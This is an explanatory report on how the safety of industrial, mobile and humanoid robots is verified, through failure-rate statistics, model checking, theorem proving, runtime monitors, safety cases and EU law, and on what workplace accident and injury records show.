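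Agility is the first humanoid maker to adopt parts of Halos, for the system its robot Digit uses to detect people. Quartz (2026) reports that Digit already works at sites run by Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota. Agility is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside agency decides on certification. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells the module, so the outside agency's decision will carry more weight.

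NVIDIA's published figures, such as more than 22,000 built-in hardware checks and over 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, mostly describe effort. Its account of Halos does not include how often Digit fails to detect a person, how often it stops when nobody is there, or how long it takes to come to a stable stop. A factory would need these numbers before letting Digit work outside a cage. The SIL 3 rating does not provide them, because it covers the island's electronics, while the network that finds people in the camera images runs on another part of the chip.

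## How is robot safety verified before and after deployment?

Running a robot and counting its failures works badly for verifying a safety function, such as stopping for a person, that should fail less than once in a million hours, because the failures are too rare to estimate their rate. Counting works for more frequent failures. If a gripper drops one box in a thousand, a few weeks of work produce enough drops to estimate the rate.

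### How long would testing take?

Suppose the box carrier's protective stop fails dangerously at a constant rate λ. The chance that it gets through a test of T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

With one failure per million hours, the upper limit of performance level (PL) d, the stop would get through 100,000 hours without a failure about 90% of the time. A clean record of that length, more than 11 years, is therefore weak evidence that the rate is any lower. For 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that a stop with this rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

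T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One robot | A thousand robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (limit of PL b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (limit of PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (limit of PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement for PL d rises to about 4.7 million hours.

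The last column is less encouraging than it looks, because a thousand robots can collect realistic hours only by working among people before anyone knows whether the robots are safe. The robots also have to run the same software throughout, so a manufacturer that retrains its policy every few weeks would never collect enough hours. And the record includes only failures that somebody noticed, while a welded contactor can stay hidden for years.

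Testing can take decades even if the dangerous moments are staged more often than they occur in normal operation. If workers step in front of the carrier 50 times an hour, they do so 150 million times in 3 million hours. A test rig that pushed a dummy into the aisle every ten seconds would need almost 48 years to reproduce that many encounters.

Designers calculate the failure rates of contactors and processors from data on thousands of identical parts, but no such data exist for a new braking routine or a network that detects people.

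### What each method needs and leaves open

Engineers therefore combine testing with methods that examine a description of the robot.

| Method | What engineers supply | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A simplified model with a finite number of states, and a requirement written as a formula | Every possible run of the model | Whether the model matches the robot; details too fine for the model |
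| Theorem proving | Equations for the robot's motion, its control rules, assumptions about the surroundings, and a formula | Every possible run, for all values of quantities such as speed | Whether the assumptions hold; whether the program follows the design |
| Simulation-based testing | The robot's real code, a simulated world and automatic checks | Hundreds or thousands of sampled runs | Situations that nobody generated; errors in the simulated physics |
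| Physical trials | The robot, volunteers and written requirements | Tens or hundreds of real runs | Rare events, and situations too dangerous to stage |

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but can't rule them out. A proof can rule them out in a model, but it can't show that the model is realistic.

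Model checkers can derive a monitor's rules, as in SMOF, but they more often check an existing design. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists applications from pilotless aircraft to robot swarms and robot football. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) points out that most of this work concerns the robot's internal structure. Two studies, one of a home assistant and one of a robot that hands objects to people, are useful exceptions because their models include a person.

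### A home assistant with 31 rules

The University of Hertfordshire runs a three-bedroom house near Hatfield for robot experiments. Sensors in the house detect when somebody opens the fridge, sits on the sofa or gets into bed. One of the robots, Care-O-bot, has an arm and a tray, and chooses its actions using 31 rules such as "if the tray is raised and empty, lower it".

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues rewrote these rules in Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together, then used software to translate the result for the model checker SPIN. The rules always give the same response to the same situation, so all the unpredictability in the model comes from the resident. The first version runs from noon to 9 p.m., and the resident has six options each hour, such as watching television,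 going to the kitchen, sending the robot there or doing nothing.

SPIN confirmed four requirements for every combination of choices:

- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet asked about it, it eventually comes over and asks whether the person wants to watch television.
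- At five o'clock, the robot eventually registers that the resident's medicine is due.

A model that gives the resident six options an hour is crude, so one person lived in the house for four and a half days while its sensors recorded 569 events. Webster and colleagues used the log to build three more models of the resident.

| Model of the resident | States that SPIN explored | Time per requirement |
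|---|---|---|
| Six options an hour | 302,000–576,000 | 10–18 seconds |
| The first 21 hours of the log, replayed exactly | 45,000–115,000 | 3–8 seconds |
| Any of 26 activities from the log and the first model | 1.1–1.3 million | Under 2 minutes |
| Any of 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.2–4.6 million | About 14 minutes |

The log stops at 21 hours because the full version was too large for the model checker. All four requirements held in all four models.

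The result is good evidence that the rules don't block one another, which is a real risk with 31 of them, but it is weaker evidence of safety. The model assumes that every sensor is always right, and it leaves out navigation and arm movement, the parts that could hurt somebody. None of the requirements concerns injury, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The formula about medicine requires only that the robot registers when it is time for medicine, so a robot that did this but never told the resident would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues describe the four requirements as a small subset, enough for a proof of concept.

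### A handover checked three ways

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues applied model checking, simulation and physical trials to the same handover task and compared the results. BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, picks up an object, holds it out and says that it is ready. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for factory use, or 60% for research.

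| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model checking with guessed sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 trials with ten volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulations after corrections | 87.8% |
| Model checking after corrections | 88.0% |

The first two answers differed because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which nobody had thought to include in the formal model. The simulated robot dropped it in 20% of runs, but the real robot did so in only 3 of 100 attempts. The volunteers' trials then revealed two more kinds of failure. In seven trials the robot failed to sense the person's pull, and in three its motion tracking briefly lost the object, so it failed to register that the person's hand was on it.

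The researchers adjusted the simulator until it failed about as often as the real robot, for example by giving the object a realistic mass and letting the simulated person pull more weakly. Correcting the formal model was harder. Entering the measured error rates left its result at almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three agreed, whereas real people who pulled too gently tended to keep doing so. The result fell to 90.0% when the researchers allowed only one reading per handover, and to 88.0% when they added dropped objects and a rare software crash.

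The close agreement at the end is less impressive than it looks. The corrected model has four ways to fail, and multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives the same result without a model checker:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

Three of these rates come from the trials, so the model's results were almost certain to match the trial results. With 100 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 80% and 94%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that agreement between the model and the trials adds confidence.

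The disagreements were more valuable. The crash occurred in one of the 500 simulations, when the motion planner responded too slowly and the robot's code didn't handle that case. It did not occur in the 100 trials, but there is about an 80% chance that 100 trials will miss a fault that appears once in 500 runs.

The other requirements show how differently the three methods cover the same robot.

| Requirement | Model checking | 500 simulations | 100 trials |
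|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps hold of the object if the person isn't ready | Always holds | Held in all 53 runs that tested it | No trial tested it |
| The robot always releases the object, decides not to, or times out | Holds with 99.8% probability | One violation, the crash | Held in all 93 trials with usable recordings |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | The model has no speeds | 63 violations | 20 violations in 98 trials |
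| The hand stays below 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of a person | The model has no speeds or distances | No run came that close | Held in all 90 trials that tested it |

The "always holds" result in the first row assumes that the modelled person never gets distracted and that the sensor never wrongly reports a person as ready. The researchers set that error rate to zero because the trials had produced no such case. The trials could not have produced one, since every volunteer had practised the task and followed the instructions. The proof therefore provides little evidence about a worker who looks away at the wrong moment.

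The most worrying result in the study is that the robot sometimes moved too fast when it returned to its starting pose. A model checker whose model leaves out speed could not have found this. Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit for that movement.

### Proving that a moving robot won't hit anyone

Neither study proves anything about collisions, which depend on exact distances and speeds that a model with a finite number of states handles poorly. Mitsch and colleagues therefore used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They studied the dynamic window, a widely used obstacle-avoidance method. In each cycle, the robot considers the curves it could drive next and rules out those on which it couldn't stop in time.

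Since a person can always walk into a stopped robot, Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest if contact occurs. As a formula,

v ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0

where v is the robot's speed and p_r and p_o are the positions of the robot and any obstacle. Whenever the robot is moving, some distance remains between them.

In each cycle the controller can always brake, and it can stay put if it is already standing. It may drive on only if the distance to every obstacle is greater than

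v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here b is the robot's braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, ε the longest time between two decisions, and V the highest speed of any obstacle. Suppose the box carrier drives at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, decides every 0.1 seconds, and shares the aisle with workers who walk at up to 1.6 metres per second.

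| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) | The robot's braking distance | 0.56 m |
| Vv/b | The worker's walking while the robot brakes | 1.20 m |
| (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)) | Movement of both before the next decision, and the extra braking if the robot speeds up in that time | 0.47 m |
| Total | | 2.24 m |

The proof works cycle by cycle, like the argument for runtime monitors. While the robot moves, its distance to every obstacle exceeds the sum of the first two terms. A robot at rest meets this condition automatically. When the robot brakes, that sum shrinks at v + V metres per second, and the gap can't close faster than that, so the condition still holds. When the robot speeds up, the third term leaves enough room for the condition to hold at the next decision. KeYmaera checked this reasoning for all curved paths the model allows.

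b, V and the other quantities are symbols in the proof, so the result holds for any values. If the manufacturer fits weaker brakes, it has to change a number but not repeat the proof. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for errors in measured position, imperfect actuators, many obstacles with different top speeds, and obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions.

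To simplify the arithmetic, the proof measures distance along two perpendicular axes and requires one of the two to be large enough. This makes the requirement somewhat stricter than necessary, because a worker standing diagonally from the carrier could stop it from driving on at up to 3.2 metres instead of 2.24.

Passive safety also permits a robot to stop in a terrible place. The carrier that stopped for a worker just behind a blind corner, and made a forklift swerve, was passively safe. Mitsch and colleagues call the stronger guarantee passive friendly safety. It requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well, a distance of

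V²/(2b_o) + τV

where b_o is the other party's braking power and τ their reaction time. For a forklift that travels at 3 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a driver who reacts within one second, this comes to 5.25 metres. The carrier would have to choose its stopping places accordingly, which means knowing where forklifts drive.

Another version, passive orientation safety, suits a robot that can't sense in every direction. The robot is responsible for collisions with obstacles in its field of view, provided that it never leaves the area it has observed, and others are responsible for running into it from behind.

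The researchers also proved that the robot can make progress. It can reach a point on a straight, empty lane, and it can cross an intersection as long as the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed. Crossing can't be proved without such an assumption, because something could block the intersection permanently.

### Checking the model while the robot works

The collision proof applies only while its assumptions hold. A child running at 3 metres per second exceeds the 1.6 metres per second assumed for V. With a V of 3, the required distance would be 3.5 metres. The proof also covers the design rather than the program that implements it. Mitsch and colleagues cite a complementary project that used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program implements the dynamic window correctly, but argued about the robot's motion only on paper.

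Mitsch and colleagues' ModelPlex method turns safety proofs into runtime monitors that check whether the real robot's behavior still fits the proved model. It derives from the model a formula that relates two successive measurements, and the robot evaluates this formula in every cycle. If the model allows the step from the first measurement to the second, the proof still applies. If it doesn't, the robot has left the conditions under which it was proved safe, and a fallback controller takes over. A similar formula checks each command before the robot carries it out, including commands from a neural network.

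Suppose the carrier's brakes have worn to half their assumed force. When it brakes from 1.5 metres per second, its speed under the model should be 1.3 after a tenth of a second, but the wheel encoders show 1.4. The monitor raises the alarm in that cycle. If a worker is already at the minimum distance, the alarm comes too late, because the fallback controller has to use the same worn brakes. But the carrier brakes at every workbench, so the monitor would probably detect the wear during an ordinary stop.

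Measurement errors limit what such a check can detect. If the speed readings can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the check can't distinguish braking at 2 metres per second squared from braking at 1.5 within a single cycle. The designers can compare readings over several cycles, or use the lower braking rate in the proof. If the scanner misses a worker altogether, the check raises no alarm, because every reading still fits the model.

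### What about learned policies?

Proving properties of a robot's neural network directly is much harder. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. Current robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which most of these tools can't analyse, although early work on them exists.

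The survey ranks methods by how much they prove and how well they scale. Exhaustive checks of a simplified model give the most formal guarantees but scale worst. Reachability analysis is in the middle, and certificates such as barrier functions scale best. Runtime monitors and falsification are less formal but more practical.

Falsification means searching for a starting situation from which the robot breaks a requirement. Any failure it finds gives engineers a concrete case to fix, but finding none doesn't prove the robot safe, because the search may have missed one. The method makes few assumptions about the network, so engineers can use it on policies that no prover can handle. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress mainly from accepting less certainty, for example by proving that a policy is safe with high probability for a short time.

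Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should not make a large model the trusted core of a robot, and should instead verify the boundaries around it. A network that detects people should also report their position, the time for which the report is valid, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and it should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Engineers can then prove that the braking rule is correct for any report that meets this contract, and test separately how often the network fails to meet the contract. This is a research agenda, so its value depends on whether somebody can build such a system, but it fits the evidence from the simpler methods.

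Testers could feasibly stage 30,000 varied encounters, and if the person-detection network missed nobody, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000. But a carrier that meets 50 people an hour and misses one in 10,000 would miss somebody every 200 hours on average. The network could therefore supplement a safety-rated scanner, but these tests would not justify removing the scanner.

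### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

Since no method covers everything, manufacturers of safety-critical systems write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. It starts with one claim, divides it into smaller ones, and continues until evidence supports each of them. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. For the box carrier, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe among trained adults in one particular hall. The supporting claims would include these:

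| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The braking rule prevents collisions while the robot moves | Theorem proof of passive safety | A person faster than the assumed speed |
| The program follows the proved rule | Code proof or tests; checks at runtime | A path by which other software can bypass the monitor |
| The robot brakes at 2 m/s² within 0.1 seconds | Trials with the heaviest load on the worst floor | Wear, oil or a new floor |
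| The scanner detects everyone in the aisle | The scanner's certificate; trials in this hall | A rack that blocks part of its field |
| The stop circuit fails less than once in a million hours | Calculation under ISO 13849-1 | A common cause that the checklist missed |
| Touching the arm at a workbench causes no injury | Force and pressure measurements | A new tool or a faster program |

The carrier is safe only if all six claims are true, so the doubts about each claim add up. If the engineers are 99% sure of each one, up to 6% doubt remains about the whole. More work on the strongest claim hardly reduces that doubt. If nobody has measured braking on the oily patch near the loading door, measuring it would help more than another year spent on the proof.

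Webster and colleagues cite a proposal by Hawkins and others to keep the safety argument separate from a second argument about why the evidence should be trusted. The handover study shows why this is useful, because three methods agreed on 88%, but two of them took that figure from the third, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Where methods disagree and nobody can find out why, Webster and colleagues suggest relying on the lowest value. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, they all support a claim of at least 92%. That is sensible unless all three share the same wrong assumption, such as that a person never gets distracted.

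A safety argument written by hand also goes out of date when the software changes. Some researchers therefore try to generate parts of it from the robot's design, as the title of *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) indicates.

After deployment, engineers can use the last column of the table as a list of things to watch. Moving a rack affects the scanner claim, while retraining the policy should affect none of the six claims if the monitor is independent of the policy. Webster and colleagues suggest treating the robot's daily operation as another source of evidence. The carrier's logs could show how fast people walk in the hall, how hard the brakes work and how often the monitor intervenes. If the logs show a worker jogging at 2.5 metres per second, the engineers have to change V before someone is hurt.

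### What European law requires

A manufacturer also has to convince the authorities that its robot is safe. EU law sets general safety requirements for machines, and harmonised standards fill in the technical detail. A standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that follow these standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"), while others have to show in some other way that their machines comply.

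The European Commission listed the revised ISO 10218 under the 2006 Machinery Directive in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015, 19 months after ISO published the standard. Its robot classes and default levels now count for the presumption of conformity. According to IBF Solutions, the listing had been uncertain because of an unresolved copyright question after the Malamud ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice dealt with public access to harmonised standards. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers should check whether the presumption also holds under the new law.

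The presumption covers only the hazards and requirements that the standard addresses, and following ISO 10218 does not show that a particular neural network detects people reliably enough.

The EU Machinery Regulation has a short list of products that manufacturers may not approve themselves, even if they follow a harmonised standard. It includes safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning, and such systems built into a machine. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body in EU law, must assess them. These machines must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. For safety software in general, a log of interventions and installed versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

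It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as evolving. A manufacturer that treats it as fixed avoids the outside assessment but risks a dispute with the authorities later. A factory that retrains a safety network itself risks taking on the manufacturer's duties, because the regulation assigns them to anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety.

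These rules favour the designs that are easiest to verify. If a learned policy drives the box carrier but a fixed monitor and a certified scanner perform every safety function, the policy is not a safety component, and the manufacturer can avoid the extra assessment for it. The manufacturer has to expect an outside assessment if a network decides when the scanner may be ignored, as in NVIDIA's design for forklifts inside lorry trailers, because the network then performs a safety function itself.

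## What do accidents and injury records show?

Accident records show how robots injure people and what kind of work they were doing at the time, but they contain too little about safeguards to show which ones protect people best. Most recorded accidents involve conventional factory robots, and many happened while somebody was clearing a jam or making a repair.

### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

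The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a census of fatal injuries at work, with a short description of each. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. The number of deaths hardly changed, from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew about eightfold over roughly the same years.

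Employers must also report severe injuries, such as amputations, to the safety agency OSHA. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports. Fixed robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

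*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study, covers injuries of every severity. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Claims from six workers who could never work again made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) compiles official Korean accident records. In 52% of the accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the person's body, and in 36% it collided with the person. The nearest European equivalent is the Finnish databases, which contain 25 severe accidents, mostly crushing.

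| Study | What it counts | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths at work in the US | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |
| Lee and colleagues | Accidents in Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 | No breakdown | No breakdown |

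Totals for robot accidents depend heavily on the search method. Institute for Supply Management's *Robotics and Outdated Safety Protocols Can Put Warehouse Workers in Harm's Way* (2022) reports an OSHA total of 45 robot cases in 40 years, 32 of them fatal. Sanders and colleagues found more cases than that in eight years of OSHA's own reports, so the total of 45 must be a large undercount. Its high share of deaths probably means it misses milder accidents.

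Layne's figure is probably too low as well, because the census has no separate code for robots. Unlike the Ohio search, Layne's also left out "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot, so it would have missed any death whose description used only that term for the robot.

### What the counts leave out

None of these counts is reported with the number of hours people spent near robots, so the seven deaths from mobile robots do not show that mobile robots are safer than fixed ones. If there was one mobile robot for every ten fixed ones, mobile robots killed about twice as many people per machine.

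Trends are also hard to interpret without data on hours worked. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. A shrinking workforce would also reduce claims, as would large employers switching to self-insurance, because the state's data mostly exclude self-insured companies.

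A "robot-related" injury does not always involve a moving robot. The Ohio claims include 222 cases of overexertion, for instance from lifting robot parts, and 114 falls, slips and trips. The robot was powered in 522 claims and unpowered in 202, and reviewers could not tell in the other 352. Control software could therefore have played a part in at most 81% of the claims, and perhaps in fewer than half.

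Suresh and colleagues also class 76% of the claims as involving collaborative use. That category includes applications such as welding and material handling, and robots built for contact with people were rare for much of the period, so the 76% figure does not mean that such robots caused the claims.

Accident counts also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes an analysis of US workplaces from 2005 to 2011, which found that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. That figure covers work injuries in general, so it is little evidence of whether any particular safeguard works.

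### Cleaning, repair and set-up

Someone was doing maintenance in at least 24 (59%) of Layne's 41 fatal cases. Seventeen descriptions give the type of maintenance, and in twelve of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of deaths during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but Layne attributes such differences partly to fuller descriptions. The true overall share may therefore be higher than 59%, since earlier descriptions may have left out maintenance.

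In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% count as normal operation, but Lee and colleagues note that these also involved abnormal tasks, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot.

The records are less clear about how often people were inside a guarded area. Lee and colleagues assign 148 of the 369 accidents to "access to dangerous places or parts", which is the closest available figure. Only ten of Layne's descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain, and a description may leave out a fence that was there. In 590 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot was caged.

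The standard precaution for such work is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch so nobody can turn it back on. The Institute for Supply Management's article attributes accidents to people who skipped this step or bypassed barriers. Lee and colleagues trace 237 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, but they also look for the reasons behind it, such as haste and heavy workloads. Their evidence for those reasons is weak because they assigned causes from accident records. They also put 335 of the 369 cases under inadequate physical capability, a category so broad that it explains little.

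Their review of three companies' risk assessments is more convincing. The assessments listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical, and none concerned stress or other psychological pressures on workers. Suppose the box carrier jams ten times a shift and a full lockout takes six minutes. Locking out every time would take an hour per shift, so risk assessors should expect some workers to reach in while the power is on. A gripper that workers can clear from a safe distance would help more than another warning sign.

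### Which safeguard failed?

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan who died in January 1979, is usually described as the first person killed by a robot. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, he had entered the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes instead that he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system had a problem.

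In this case the safeguards seem to have been absent. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports the family's claim that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded the family $10 million against the manufacturer. Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, explains that the manufacturer later settled and tried and failed to recover the money from Ford. The robot kept working after the accident, and half an hour passed before anyone found the body.

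Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 after bypassing a working safeguard. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it and accidentally started the robot, which crushed him. Posch adds that his colleagues did not know they could stop the robot by opening the fence, which shows that people nearby need to know how to trigger an emergency stop.

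In a similar case in 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, avoiding the gate that would have stopped the robot. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* records that the back end of the robot pinned the operator against a steel pole. The pole was a safeguard meant to restrict the arm's movement. The robot then stalled and kept pressing on the operator's chest.

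An interlocked door can also work as designed and still fail to protect a worker inside the machine, because its switch cannot detect a person behind it. *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's summary of an OSHA record, describes a February 2019 accident in which a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door from inside. The robot arm then struck the worker, causing severe internal injuries.

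In 2018 a worker died after adjusting a sensor in a robot cell and asking the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker watched two complete cycles and stepped into one robot's pod during the third. No safeguard stopped the robot when the worker entered. Testing a repair usually requires the robot to move, so lockout cannot protect the person watching it. The usual protection is reduced speed and an enabling switch held by that person.

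Mobile robots have no fixed boundary to guard. One of the deaths Layne describes occurred when a worker tried to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift and it started moving again. The box carrier could do the same. If packing film covers its scanner, the carrier stops. If it then resumes by itself once the view is clear, a worker kneeling in front of the wheels to pull off the film may restart it. Requiring a manual restart after this kind of stop would remove the danger.

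In 2016, a security robot made by the Californian company Knightscope drove into a toddler. Its safeguards could not detect a child lying on the floor. The accident would not appear in any of the four studies, because they cover only people at work. This is a serious gap for service robots, whose victims are as likely to be customers, patients or children as employees.

### Recent cases and humanoids

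On 17 September 2025 a machine killed Robert Cherone at a Palermo's Pizza factory near Milwaukee. Wisconsin Public Radio's *45-Year-Old Worker Crushed By Machine at Palermo’s New Factory* (2025) cites the medical examiner's finding that a robotic machine crushed him. Food Manufacturing's *Robotic Machine Crushes Worker at Pizza Factory* adds that he had worked as a sanitation manager, but this does not establish that he was cleaning the machine. Safety Record's *OSHA Violations in West Milwaukee, Wisconsin* lists an inspection of Palermo Villa, Inc. with $52,960 in penalties, but does not link the inspection to his death. These accounts do not establish whether a safeguard was absent, bypassed, unable to detect him or insufficient.

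Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, according to Mint. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work near people yet. The same article mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced out of control in a restaurant. Any separation the performance's organisers had planned was insufficient if the robot's foot could reach a child. The restaurant case may have been a software fault, an operator's mistake or a broken part, and a video alone isn't enough to tell which.

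### Why software faults hardly appear

Software faults barely show up in these statistics because most of the studies have no category for them. The closest is "maloperation", which Lee and colleagues applied to 35 accidents, but it combines worker mistakes with robot malfunctions. Layne classified the type of robot, its mobility and whether maintenance was under way, but not what made the robot move.

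Court records have the same gap. Levin's opinion calls the machine that killed Williams "malfunctioning" without tracing the malfunction to software, wiring or a sensor. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* describes a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, who was inspecting machinery when a robot struck her head. The suit alleges that the robot should not have been able to reach the area where she was. If that is true, a limit on the robot's workspace failed, and software could well have been involved, but the allegation does not establish the cause.

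The low number of known software faults is therefore not evidence that robot software is safe. It is also not evidence that software faults are an unrecognized cause of deaths, since many of the documented deaths can be explained without them.

### What reports would need to record

If the box carrier hits a worker's leg, the scanner may have missed the leg, the monitor may have received the reading and failed to brake, or the brakes may have been worn. The Ohio descriptions are only one to three sentences long, so in each case the compensation claim would probably contain much the same statement that a robot struck an employee in an aisle.

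Some improvements to the records would be easy to make. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, and Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured descriptions. When Layne wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These codes would reduce the need for keyword searches, which investigators in Washington State also use, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. Comparing safety mechanisms would require more detailed records.

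| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model and software version | Whether accidents cluster in one design or follow an update |
| Operating mode, and whether the power was on | Whether the safeguards were supposed to be working |
| Each safeguard fitted, and whether it was active | Whether it was absent, bypassed or insufficient |
| Sensor readings, commands and monitor decisions in the last minute | Whether the scanner was blind, the software wrong or the brakes weak |
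| Operating hours and encounters with people | How often accidents happen for a given exposure |
| Near misses, by a common definition | Which designs come close to hurting people |

Near misses matter because severe injuries are too rare for most comparisons. Suppose two fleets each work 10 million hours near people, and one causes ten severe injuries and the other five. If both designs were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. If the fleets instead had 100 and 50 near misses, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.01% of the time.

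Near misses have to be defined independently of the safeguard. If reports counted every intervention by a monitor, a safety filter that brakes early and gently would look worse than one that waits until the last moment. A fairer measure would be how often a moving robot came closer to a person than its stopping distance. A separate sensor would have to measure this, because otherwise a robot whose scanner misses people would report no near misses.
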